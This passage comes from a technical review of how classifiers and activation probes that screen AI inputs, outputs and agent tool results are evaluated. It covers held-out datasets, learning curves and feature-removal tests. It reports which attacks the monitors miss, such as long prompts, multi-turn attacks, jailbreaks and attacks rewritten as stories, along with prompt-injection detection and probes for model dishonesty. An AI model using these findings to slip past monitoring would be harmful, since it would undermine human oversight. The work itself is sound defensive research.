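The eleven datasets that contain only malicious or only harmless prompts are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a gap remains without them. Fomin repeated the comparison on mixed datasets alone and found an average gap of 12.5 points across five of them, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. This is a weighted average over datasets, so it isn't directly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in pooled AUROC.

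The five datasets exclude BIPIA, which is 95.3% malicious. Including it raises the average gap to 41.1 points. This figure can't come from the same probes as the main results, because those probes average about 74% accuracy on the six mixed datasets, so their average gap could be at most 26 points. The most likely explanation is that Fomin retrained the probes on mixed datasets only. That would have excluded the other two collections of planted instructions, which are entirely malicious, so the probes would have been tested on BIPIA without training on anything like it.

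LODO results also depend on how similar the remaining datasets are to the one held out. When Fomin held out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, combined accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because training on either one had helped the probe classify the other. Across all categories, accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than under LODO, and on LLMail, a set of e-mail attacks, it rose by 9.9 points when the related datasets were also held out.

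Overlap between datasets can also make leave-one-dataset-out testing too easy. Fomin found that 10.5% of the samples had exact copies in another dataset, all of them harmless prompts in harmless-only datasets. Some "unseen" harmless prompts were therefore in the training data, so removing the copies would probably widen the gap.

Fomin's results come from these 17 datasets, and a company's real traffic may differ from them. LODO will underestimate the loss in deployment if the datasets were all built in similar ways, but it may overestimate the loss if they are stranger than real traffic.

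### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data, the last of them on Gemma-3-27B and the rest on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Change in overall LODO score, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
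| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Remove the directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Set features identified as shortcuts to zero | +0.7 |

None of the methods came close to recovering the accuracy lost on held-out datasets. Several mostly moved errors from one dataset to another. For instance, training against a classifier that identifies the dataset raised accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered it on Mosscap by 9. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

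Later work has had more success by changing the probe's input. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a suffix to each input that asks the language model to classify it, then trains the probe on the resulting activations. These probes ranked prompts from held-out datasets better, even when the suffix offered meaningless labels, so the gain seems to come mostly from having the model classify the input rather than from the definition of harm. The paper does not claim to eliminate Fomin's gap.

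Kale and Vishwanath (2026) point out in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that the standard test for probes that screen an agent's tool outputs is very easy to pass. A classifier that uses only the text's length and its position in the conversation reaches an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Kale and Vishwanath added harmless counterparts of the attacks to the training data, both the same conversations without the planted instruction and harmless text formatted like such an instruction.

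In applications that appeared in training, false alarms across six open models fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on clean conversations and from 92–98% to 3–16% on the harmless look-alikes. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but how many attacks the probes caught depended on the model and on how the team set the threshold. The method reduced one error, flagging text for its format, and that improvement carried over to new applications better than detection did.

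### Harder splits inside one dataset

A developer with only one dataset can't use LODO but can still avoid a random split. The simplest way is to group examples that obviously belong together, as Mishra and colleagues did with the responses to each prompt. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a study of judges that read responses, also grouped 16 models' answers to each question.

Grouping by question requires knowing in advance which examples are related. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (Züfle, Dankers and Titov, 2023) instead uses a model to find the groups. The paper studies hate speech in social-media posts, using four small BERT-family language models, and predates most of the current work on guards for chatbots.

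They first fine-tuned a model to detect hate speech and recorded its internal representation of each post, a list of numbers like the activations that probes use. They then grouped the posts with k-means clustering, which divides points into $k$ groups and puts each point in the group with the nearest centre. They assigned whole clusters to training or test, adding individual posts where necessary so that the test set contained 10% of the posts and had the same proportion of each label as the training set. Without matching proportions, a change in the mix of labels could have lowered the score.

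They chose the test clusters in two ways. Subset-Sum-Split takes any combination of clusters with the right total number of posts for each label. Closest-Split starts with the cluster farthest from all the rest and adds its neighbours until the test set is full, so the training set contains almost nothing from a whole region of the model's internal space.

On a Reddit dataset, the models' F1 for hate speech was about 82% with a random split and mostly between 0 and 25% with Closest-Split. On HateXplain, which has three labels, F1 averaged over the labels fell by around 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below. Subset-Sum-Split also lowered the scores, but the size of the drop varied a lot between runs.

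The models trained on the harder split of HateXplain failed on the region removed from their training data, but they had still learned the task. When Züfle and colleagues tested them on a separate random sample of posts, they did about as well as ordinary models.

The check doesn't show why the region is hard. In one split, the test posts lay between the areas the model associated with hateful posts and with normal posts. These may be borderline posts that any model would struggle with, even after training on similar ones. Moving half of the region into the training data and testing on the other half would help show whether the posts are hard because they are unfamiliar or because they are ambiguous.

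The splits were also difficult for models other than the one used to build them. No single visible property of the posts explained the difficulty on both datasets. On HateXplain, the drop was larger when training and test posts shared fewer words, while on Reddit it was larger when the training data contained too few posts from some categories of hate keyword. The team advises against using the scores to predict performance in practice, which they probably underestimate because the splits were designed to find where a model is weakest.

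In Fomin's results, activations were more similar on average for prompts from the same dataset (0.751) than for prompts from different datasets (0.662), so holding out a dataset is somewhat like holding out a cluster. But a dataset's boundary depends on how people collected the data, not on the classifier's mistakes, so the result is less of a worst case and easier to interpret.

A split inside one benchmark isn't necessarily easier than a test on outside data. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), a study of probes on agents, found that medium-sized training sets improved performance faster on an outside dataset than on attack setups held out from the original benchmark. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that no split suits every purpose and that testers should choose one that fits their question.

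### Longer prompts and longer conversations

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked which changes in real traffic would defeat their probes for cyberattack requests. The probes screen inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not its outputs. The training data included short attacks, attacks that develop over several conversation turns, and legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. It contained no long prompts, no known jailbreaks applied to attack requests, and no attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

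A plain average over all tokens dilutes the few harmful ones in a long attack. An attention probe uses a weighted average instead and learns which tokens to weight more, but even small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can add up and outweigh the harmful ones. The long test prompts for ordinary traffic averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Taking the single highest-scoring token avoids the dilution. It has the opposite weakness, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. The design that the team selected for further experiments is a compromise. It computes a weighted average in each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result:

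$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},\qquad f(S)=\max_t\,\bar v_t .$$

Here $v_j$ is the probe's score for token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the weight it gives that token. A short harmful passage can now raise the overall score no matter how much harmless code surrounds it, and one odd token has less influence than it would if its score were used alone.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
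|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention in training, highest token in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
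| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The attention-based probes differ little in the first column. On long prompts, however, the ordinary attention probe misses 87.9% of attacks and the selected one misses 3.0%, although neither was trained on long prompts. Training on long prompts also works, but it was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The probe that uses only the highest-scoring token looks almost perfect except in the last column, where it flags 44% of ordinary long prompts.

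A probe's architecture affected its test error far more than its random starting point did. The team trained each probe from 100 random starting points. Choosing the one that did best on validation data, instead of the median one, typically lowered the weighted test error by 0.3 percentage points. Choosing the best architecture instead of the plain average lowered it by 3.9 points.

The selected probe still missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. It also missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included attacks of this kind, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the misses. They may be partly because the validation data used to set the threshold contained no multi-turn conversations. Cyberattack requests also closely resemble legitimate security work, so lowering the threshold to catch more attacks will flag more harmless questions.

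When the probe passed its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a somewhat lower weighted error than either alone. The team also reports a combination with a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that more data could change the ranking of the best systems.

### Training on several input formats

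An agent's log can describe the same misuse as a chat message in a very different format, and most guard models were trained only on chats. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, logs of one agent, and logs of several agents working together. They combined these with the original prompts and responses to get 8,482 training examples, and used them to retrain the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

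The training combines three objectives. The first is ordinary classification into safe and unsafe. The second, a contrastive loss, pulls together the internal representations of different versions of the same case:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ctr}}=-\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i^{\top}z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i^{\top}z_a/\tau)} .$$

Here, $z_i$ represents example $i$, $P(i)$ contains the other versions of its case with the same label, and $A(i)$ contains all the examples compared with it. $I$ is the set of examples that have at least one such version, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is low when an example is closer to other versions of its own case than to different cases. The third objective penalizes differences between the guard's confidence and its accuracy.

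Pham and colleagues tested the guard on three benchmarks. ATBench consists of long logs of agents using tools. PolicyGuardBench asks whether an agent's actions break a written policy, and DynaBench asks the same about interactions under policies that change from case to case. The table gives F1 for unsafe cases, on a scale of 0 to 100, with the averages worked out from the paper's results:

| Version | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
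|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Retrained, classification only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| Classification and confidence | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 |
| Classification and contrastive | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| All three (UniGuard) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

UniGuard's F1 is 45.1 points higher on average than the original guard's. Ordinary classification training on the new examples accounts for 32.1 of those points, or 71%. Some of that gain may come from a design change, because the retrained versions use a separate classification layer instead of writing out a verdict. Adding the contrastive loss raises F1 by another 13.5 points.

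Pham and colleagues estimate that the contrastive loss contributes 20.5 points. They measured this by removing the contrastive loss while keeping the confidence objective, which lowers F1 when used without the contrastive loss. The confidence objective does bring UniGuard's confidence closer to its accuracy. With all three objectives, the two differ by 7.9 points on average, compared with about 30 without the confidence objective.

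After the retraining, F1 on familiar text fell by only 0.35 points on average across eight tests on prompts and responses. Guards built for one format had much more uneven results. PolicyGuard-4B, for example, scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench and 7.1 on ATBench.

An F1 of 66.4 on ATBench is still hard to interpret, because a guard that flags everything scores 66.7 on a benchmark where half the cases are unsafe. The original guard's F1 of 9.8 probably means that it flagged almost nothing, so a large rise in F1 could come partly from flagging more cases, whether or not they are harmful. AUROC or false-positive rates would help to show whether the guard had become better at recognizing harm.

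The formats are also less new than "unseen" suggests. About 70% of the training examples are agent logs, and ATBench counts as unseen only because its logs have a different layout. Leaving single-agent logs out of the training data lowered F1 on ATBench from 66.4 to 62.4, and leaving out multi-agent logs lowered it to 63.1, but the other kind of log stayed in the training data each time. Leaving out prompts, responses or conversations lowered F1 by less than half a point on any of the three benchmarks.

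The policy benchmarks are a stronger test because the main training data contained no written policies. Adding examples based on PolicyGuardBench's own training set raised F1 on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but raised it by less than half a point on each of the other two.

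## Do classifiers stay accurate with less training data?

Pham and colleagues needed only 8,482 examples to retrain their guard for agent logs, but they started from a Qwen3Guard model that had already trained on more than a million. A developer who wants to catch a new kind of misuse may have only a few labelled cases of it. To check whether those are enough, the developer can draw a learning curve, which plots a classifier's test score against the number of training examples.

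### How to measure a learning curve

Suppose the developer has a pool of 20,000 labelled responses and a separate test set. The developer shuffles the pool, trains one classifier on the first 500 responses, another on the first 1,000, and so on, and scores each on the same test set. The training sets are nested, meaning that each contains all the smaller ones, so a higher score at the next size comes from the added examples and not from a change in the others. The developer then repeats the process with new shuffles and averages the results:

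$$\bar M(n)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} M\big(f_{S_n^{(r)}},\,T\big),\qquad S_{500}^{(r)}\subset S_{1000}^{(r)}\subset S_{2500}^{(r)}\subset\dots$$

Here $S_n^{(r)}$ contains the first $n$ examples of shuffle $r$, $f_S$ is the classifier trained on them, $T$ is the fixed test set and $M$ is the measure, such as F1 or AUROC. When $n$ is small, the spread between shuffles matters as much as the average, because in practice the developer will have only one set of ten examples, and it may produce a worse classifier than the average set would.

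Differences in training length can make having less data look more harmful than it is. Developers often fix the number of passes over the data (epochs), so a classifier with a tenth of the examples also gets a tenth of the updates to its weights and may score badly because it trained too briefly.

### Three kinds of scarcity

Training data can be scarce in three ways: few examples overall, few harmful examples among many harmless ones, or few distinct sources, as when one team wrote all the harmful examples or one model generated them. A standard learning curve varies only the total number of examples.

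A simple probe shows why these are different problems. Imagine one that compares the average activations of harmful and harmless examples. If an activation has variance $\sigma^2$ within each class, the estimated difference between the two averages has an error with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{harmful}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{harmless}}}\right).$$

With five examples of each class, this is $0.40\sigma^2$. Raising the number of harmless examples to 1,750 halves it to about $0.20\sigma^2$, but reducing it further requires more harmful examples.

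The formula assumes that the examples are independent, which examples from the same source usually are not. If the harmful examples come from $k$ sources with $m$ examples each, the error in their average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{source}}}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{km}.$$

The first term reflects differences between sources, so collecting more examples from the same sources does not reduce it. If both variances are 1, the two terms add up to 0.501 for a thousand examples from two sources, but only 0.11 for a hundred examples from ten sources. Guard models are far more complicated than this probe, but they can have the same problem.

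### Guard models trained on 500 to 5,000 examples

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) measured how performance changes with the amount of training data for guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote the reasoning for these examples after seeing the correct labels. The guard model receives a prompt and a response together and judges each of them.

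At each size, the team drew four random subsets, trained a guard on each and scored it on the same benchmarks, five for prompts and four for responses. The last row comes from a single guard trained on all the data:

| Training examples | F1, prompts | F1, responses | F1, overall | Standard deviation of overall F1 between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.746 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.003 |
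| 2,500 | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.844 | 0.827 | 0.840 | 0.005 |
| Full set | 0.846 | 0.836 | 0.841 | – |

Overall F1 rises by 9.4 points between 500 and 5,000 training examples, and by a further 0.1 with the full training set. The plateau is clearer for prompts than for responses. For responses, the full set adds 0.9 points, though that is close to the variation between subsets. The paper does not report the size of the full set, so it is unclear how much data a developer would save by stopping at 5,000 examples.

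Much of the rise before the plateau may come from longer training. At the paper's settings of five epochs and 32 examples per update, a guard trained on 500 examples gets about 78 updates, and one trained on 5,000 gets about 780. The team also trained a guard on 500 examples for 50 epochs, also about 780 updates, and its F1 was 0.828. Repeating the same 500 examples closed most of the gap, although this result comes from one subset rather than an average of four.

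The guards also started with a lot of relevant knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.774 before any of this training, which is higher than the average score of guards trained on 500 examples for five epochs. The learning curve's horizontal axis shows the number of labelled examples but excludes the text from which Llama had already learned what harmful requests look like.

Overall F1 can also stay nearly level with less training data while F1 on one kind of data drops. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained guards on another dataset, Aegis 2.0, overall F1 was 0.841 with 5,000 examples and 0.846 with all of them. But on Aegis's own test responses, F1 was 0.740 with 5,000 examples and 0.844 with the full set. The guards trained on 5,000 examples scored higher on other tests, including by 3.6 points on WildGuard's prompts, so the average barely changed. A developer whose traffic resembled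 the Aegis responses would have good reason to use all the data.

The paper concludes that classifiers that reason before giving a verdict need less training data than those that give one directly. But the direct classifier was trained only on the full WildGuardMix set, and it scored 0.832. The reasoning classifier matched that score with a fraction of the data, and perhaps a direct classifier could have too. Testing the claim would require training both kinds on several amounts of data and comparing their scores at each amount.

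### Probes trained on one to ten positive examples

Developers who monitor a model for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary examples but only a few bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested probes under these conditions in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They tested detection of spam and dishonesty, so the results bear only indirectly on misuse.

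For spam, the probes read Gemma-2-9b's activations on e-mails from the Enron-Spam dataset. For dishonesty, they read Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations on its own answers in MASK, a benchmark of prompts that pressure a model to lie. The researchers trained the probes with 1 to 10 positive examples, meaning spam e-mails or dishonest answers. They paired these with either the same number of negative examples or a large fixed number, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. They repeated the experiment over ten random shuffles of the data and always tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

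The table shows how much the large set of negatives changed the results compared with balanced training, averaged over the five probe designs with the highest AUROC. It also covers probes trained on the Enron e-mails and tested on text messages:

| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron e-mails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
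| MASK answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives raised AUROC mainly when positives were very scarce, which is consistent with the error formula for the simple probe. With 50 or more positives, the averages are already fairly precise, so extra negatives help less. The benefit mostly disappeared on text messages, where recall fell. The extra negatives were ordinary Enron e-mails, which may do little to help the probes recognise an ordinary text message.

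These figures compare two ways of training, so they do not establish that a probe trained on three positives is accurate enough to use. They may also overstate how well the method works, because they come from the five best probe designs, which someone with only three positives could not identify. The researchers also removed examples that the underlying model got wrong, to test whether a probe can find information the model already contains. A monitor in use would have to classify those examples too.

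Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried to make up for scarce positives by having GPT-4o-mini write more spam modeled on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance generally fell when they raised the number of positives to ten or twenty times the original. They suspect the probes had begun to learn the style of the generated e-mails, some of which were very similar to each other.

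Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive training examples. In tests on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the advantage was greatest with 1 to 10 positives, but the next size up was not always better. On text messages, for example, probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes did better than those on the 4-billion-parameter model.

### Do better features make up for scarce data?

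A probe might need fewer training examples if its input already had a separate feature for each concept, because it might then only have to find the right feature. Sparse autoencoders are designed to provide such features. They convert a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given text. Many of the non-zero numbers correspond to something a person can name, such as a mention of basketball.

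*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks using activations from Gemma-2-9B. A few tasks involve hateful or toxic text, but most are unrelated to harm, such as deciding whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, the researchers trained probes on 20 amounts of data, from 2 to 1,024 examples. They used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods and recorded its test AUROC, then repeated the selection with sparse-autoencoder probes among the options.

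Adding sparse-autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any training-set size. It also did not help in a separate test where positive examples made up as little as 5% of the training data. The researchers repeated both tests on Llama-3.1-8B and got the same result. Sparse-autoencoder probes did better on some individual tasks, but the researchers could not use validation data to identify those tasks reliably enough to raise the average.

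Validation is hardly possible with the smallest training sets. With two or three examples, the researchers had to choose settings by their scores on the training data. With 4 to 12, they repeatedly trained on all but two examples and tested on those two. Most methods got a perfect validation AUROC when data were this scarce, so these scores could not be used to separate good probes from bad ones. A developer with ten examples of misuse can expect perfect validation scores even from probes that will fail in use.

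### Does needing little data make a classifier robust?

If a classifier learns a task from a few examples, the model behind it may already represent the right concept. Training then only has to connect that concept to a label, and a small dataset gives the classifier less chance to learn quirks of the data. Results from Sreedhar and colleagues offer some support for this. Seven of the nine benchmarks for their WildGuardMix guards come from other datasets, so the plateau at 5,000 examples does not only reflect performance on familiar data. On two more benchmarks, with safety policies the guards had not trained on, the guard trained on 500 examples for 50 epochs averaged 0.864, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on the full set.

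But a shortcut may also take very few examples to learn. In the earlier example where all harmful responses were numbered lists, a classifier could learn the formatting rule from one harmful and one harmless response. It would then score 100% on a random split no matter how much more training data it got, and it would still fail on harmful responses written as paragraphs. A real task in the sparse-autoencoder study has a similar weakness, because a single feature that responds mainly to punctuation separates human-written from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82.

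More training data removes false patterns that arise by chance, but not those that come from how people built the dataset. Suppose a probe can choose among 16,384 yes-or-no features that are as random as coin tosses. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the labels of ten examples exactly, so about 16 of them will. With twenty examples, probably none will. A pattern built into the dataset, such as the numbered lists, remains however many examples are added from the same sources. A learning curve on a random split can reveal only the chance patterns, which keep the score low until they disappear.

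Accuracy that rises with more training data is also ambiguous, because a misuse classifier whose labels depend on the source of each example could improve by getting better at identifying sources rather than misuse. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) trained image models to recognise which dataset a picture came from. Their accuracy on new pictures rose from 43.2% with 10,000 training images per dataset to 76.8% with a million.

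A feature with the right meaning may still work only on a narrow range of text. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for living rooms that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.999, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. A probe could learn to use that feature from very few English examples, and a learning curve measured in English would not show the problem.

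A learning curve that plots loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, can also make a classifier look much worse than it is. Cunningham and colleagues compared fully fine-tuned prompt classifiers with larger models in which they had retrained only the last few layers. The partly retrained models had a much higher loss on data like the training data, but they did about as well as the fully fine-tuned models on new jailbreaks and ordinary traffic.

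### Varying examples and sources separately

To find out whether a classifier lacks examples or sources, a tester can vary the two independently. The tester first sets aside several whole sources for the final test, as in leave-one-dataset-out testing. From the remaining sources, the tester builds training sets of different sizes and draws each size from a small or a large number of sources. Here is how the results might look for an imaginary classifier:

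| Training examples | Training sources | AUROC, new examples from the training sources | AUROC, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

An ordinary learning curve for this classifier would use the third column, where even 500 examples seem to be enough. On held-out sources, training on ten times as many examples from the same two sources adds one point, while drawing the 500 examples from ten sources instead of two adds ten points. The developer should therefore look for new sources rather than collect more examples from the existing ones.

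The comparison is fair only if other conditions stay the same. Every source needs harmful and harmless examples in similar proportions, since otherwise adding a source also changes how well an example's source predicts its label. All the classifiers should get the same number of training updates. The tester also has to repeat the experiment with different random choices of sources, because a larger selection is more likely to include one that closely resembles a test source, as AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other in Fomin's study.

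None of the studies above includes this full experiment on a misuse classifier. The closest is Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's separate classifiers for prompts and responses about chemical weapons. The team fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on different amounts of synthetic data and measured recall with the false-positive rate held below a fixed limit. Both classifiers' recall improved substantially with more data. In another test, the team used a quarter of the data and varied how many kinds of transformation it contained, such as translations, ciphers and jailbreak templates. More kinds generally improved recall too.

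One test varies the amount of training data and the other varies its variety, so neither measures how the two effects combine. The transformations are all applied to synthetic text that Claude models generated from one written set of rules, so adding a cipher does not add an independent source of data.

The held-out test data were less new to the response classifier than they seem. The team held out 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, but the response classifier reads only the model's replies, and a new kind of prompt can produce a familiar kind of reply. The classifier did better on the held-out set than on the ordinary one. The team suspects that some of the unfamiliar jailbreaks also made the model write worse replies, which looked more suspicious. A test of a response classifier has to hold out kinds of response as well as kinds of prompt.

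Research on images has come closer to separating the two effects. *Exploring Dataset-Scale Indicators of Data Quality* (2023) compared adding pictures to the existing categories in a training set with adding new categories of the same size. Adding categories improved accuracy more than adding pictures did, and it also improved robustness. Categories of pictures differ from sources of text, though, so the result supports the design of the experiment better than it supports any prediction about classifiers that screen AI outputs.

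Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Filling the four rows of the table with ten random draws each takes 40 training runs, which require little compute for a probe. For a guard model, Sreedhar and colleagues report one to four hours per run on a machine with eight GPUs, so the whole experiment would take 40 to 160 hours. Finding enough suitable sources may be harder, since most of Fomin's prompt datasets contain only malicious or only harmless examples.

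## What remains when the strongest features are removed?

A developer who cannot find enough new sources can still test a suspected shortcut, such as numbered lists, by removing it and measuring how well the classifier performs.

If the score drops only slightly after a feature is removed, the classifier may never have used that feature, or another feature may carry the same information. A large drop can mean that the classifier relied on a shortcut, or that the tester removed real evidence of harm.

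### Four ways to test a feature

Suppose the developer suspects that a response classifier flags list formatting. Four tests are available, and they answer different questions:

| Test | What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-only baseline | Trains a simple classifier that sees only whether a response is a list | Does the feature predict the labels in this dataset? |
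| Removal at test time | Strips the formatting from the test responses and scores the existing classifier | Does this classifier react to the feature? |
| Removal with retraining | Strips the formatting from all responses and trains a new classifier | Does the remaining text contain enough information for the task? |
| Internal removal | Leaves the text alone and removes the parts of the model's internal representation that carry the feature | Do the verdicts depend on those parts? |

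A feature-only baseline predicts labels from surface features, without using the classifier. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built one for TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs a true answer to each question with a false one. It uses six features of an answer, such as its length and how often it uses negation, and ignores the question. It labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. A model could therefore beat chance on TruthfulQA without judging whether the answers are true, but the baseline can't show that any particular model does so.

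A baseline that scores near chance does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. It tests only the features the tester thought of. A baseline that uses only the answers, for example, misses patterns that depend on the question and answer together. The method also works outside ordinary text, such as with baselines given only a protein's length and composition.

Testers can examine the classifier itself by removing features at test time, as they do with trace detectors when they mask tool names. However, the altered text may be unlike anything in the training data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that it is then hard to tell whether the score fell because the feature mattered or because the input was unfamiliar.

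Removing features can make test inputs unlike the data a classifier was trained on, and retraining addresses this. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the procedure for image classifiers as "remove and retrain", in which new models train on images with the chosen pixels already removed. But the score then comes from a new model, so it describes the data more than the original classifier. Each set of removed features also needs its own training run, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) questions whether retraining is always necessary.

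Internal removal often uses projection. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one that carry the feature, the tester replaces each list of activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h ,$$

which has no component along those directions. Someone first has to find the directions, usually by training another classifier to predict the feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that such a classifier will rarely use the intended feature alone. It also picks up whatever correlates with the feature, so the projection can delete information that the main task needs.

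### Correlated features and legitimate evidence

Suppose every list in the training data also contains many line breaks. If the developer deletes the numbers and retrains, the new classifier can count line breaks and still score 100%. Deleting only the line breaks doesn't change the score either. From each test, the developer could conclude that the deleted feature is unimportant, although formatting may be all that the classifier uses.

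Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label $Y$ and two features $X_1$ and $X_2$,

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2)=I(Y;X_2)+I(Y;X_1\mid X_2).$$

Removing $X_1$ and retraining loses only the last term, which is what $X_1$ adds once $X_2$ is known. If $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, that term is zero, even if the original classifier relied heavily on $X_1$. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) mentions this kind of substitution as a possible reason why removing features and retraining may reduce accuracy only slightly in its data.

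The TruthfulQA baseline has two features that measure negation. One counts negative words and the other records whether the answer opens with one. Namjoo and colleagues retrained the baseline without them:

| Features removed | AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.715 | – |
| Opening negation | 0.714 | 0.001 |
| Count of negative words | 0.641 | 0.074 |
| All negation features | 0.592 | 0.123 |

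Removing the features one at a time lowers performance by a total of 0.075, while removing them together lowers it by 0.123. A tester who removed only the opening negation would have concluded that it hardly matters.

Removing correlated features as a group avoids this mistake, but a larger group is more likely to include legitimate evidence. The questions in TruthfulQA are about common misconceptions, so true answers often contain "no" or "not" for good reason, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. The same problem arises with dangerous words in misuse classification. The name of an explosive is a shortcut if it makes a classifier flag a history question, but it is also part of what makes a request for building instructions harmful. A classifier that loses accuracy without such words may have been using them properly.

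Developers can also leave the feature in the text and change the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Kale and Vishwanath did this for the format of planted instructions by adding matched harmless examples. On familiar applications, with a threshold set on normal traffic, their probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% without the added examples. The same data also improved a filter that reads only text.

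Namjoo and colleagues instead deleted examples. They repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most reinforced the surface features and refitted the baseline, stopping when its AUROC was at most 0.53. This left 476 of the 790 pairs. They then trained nine classifiers of true and false statements, once on the full set and once on the reduced set. On 131 new pairs written so that the surface features pointed to the wrong answer, eight of the nine did better after training on the reduced set, five of them by a statistically significant margin. Two of those five still scored below the 50% expected from guessing. On 131 naturally written pairs, none of the nine classifiers' scores changed significantly.

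### Probes tested on prompts with the harm taken out

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied several of these tests to probes that detect malicious prompts. The probes read the last layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models at the last token of the prompt and use nothing from the response. Each probe was trained on one harmless and one malicious dataset, with up to 500 prompts from each. On a random split, accuracy was above 98% for every combination.

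The team compared the probes with naive Bayes, a simple method that counts words and short word sequences. For a prompt $x$ that contains the sequence $g$ a total of $n_g(x)$ times, it computes

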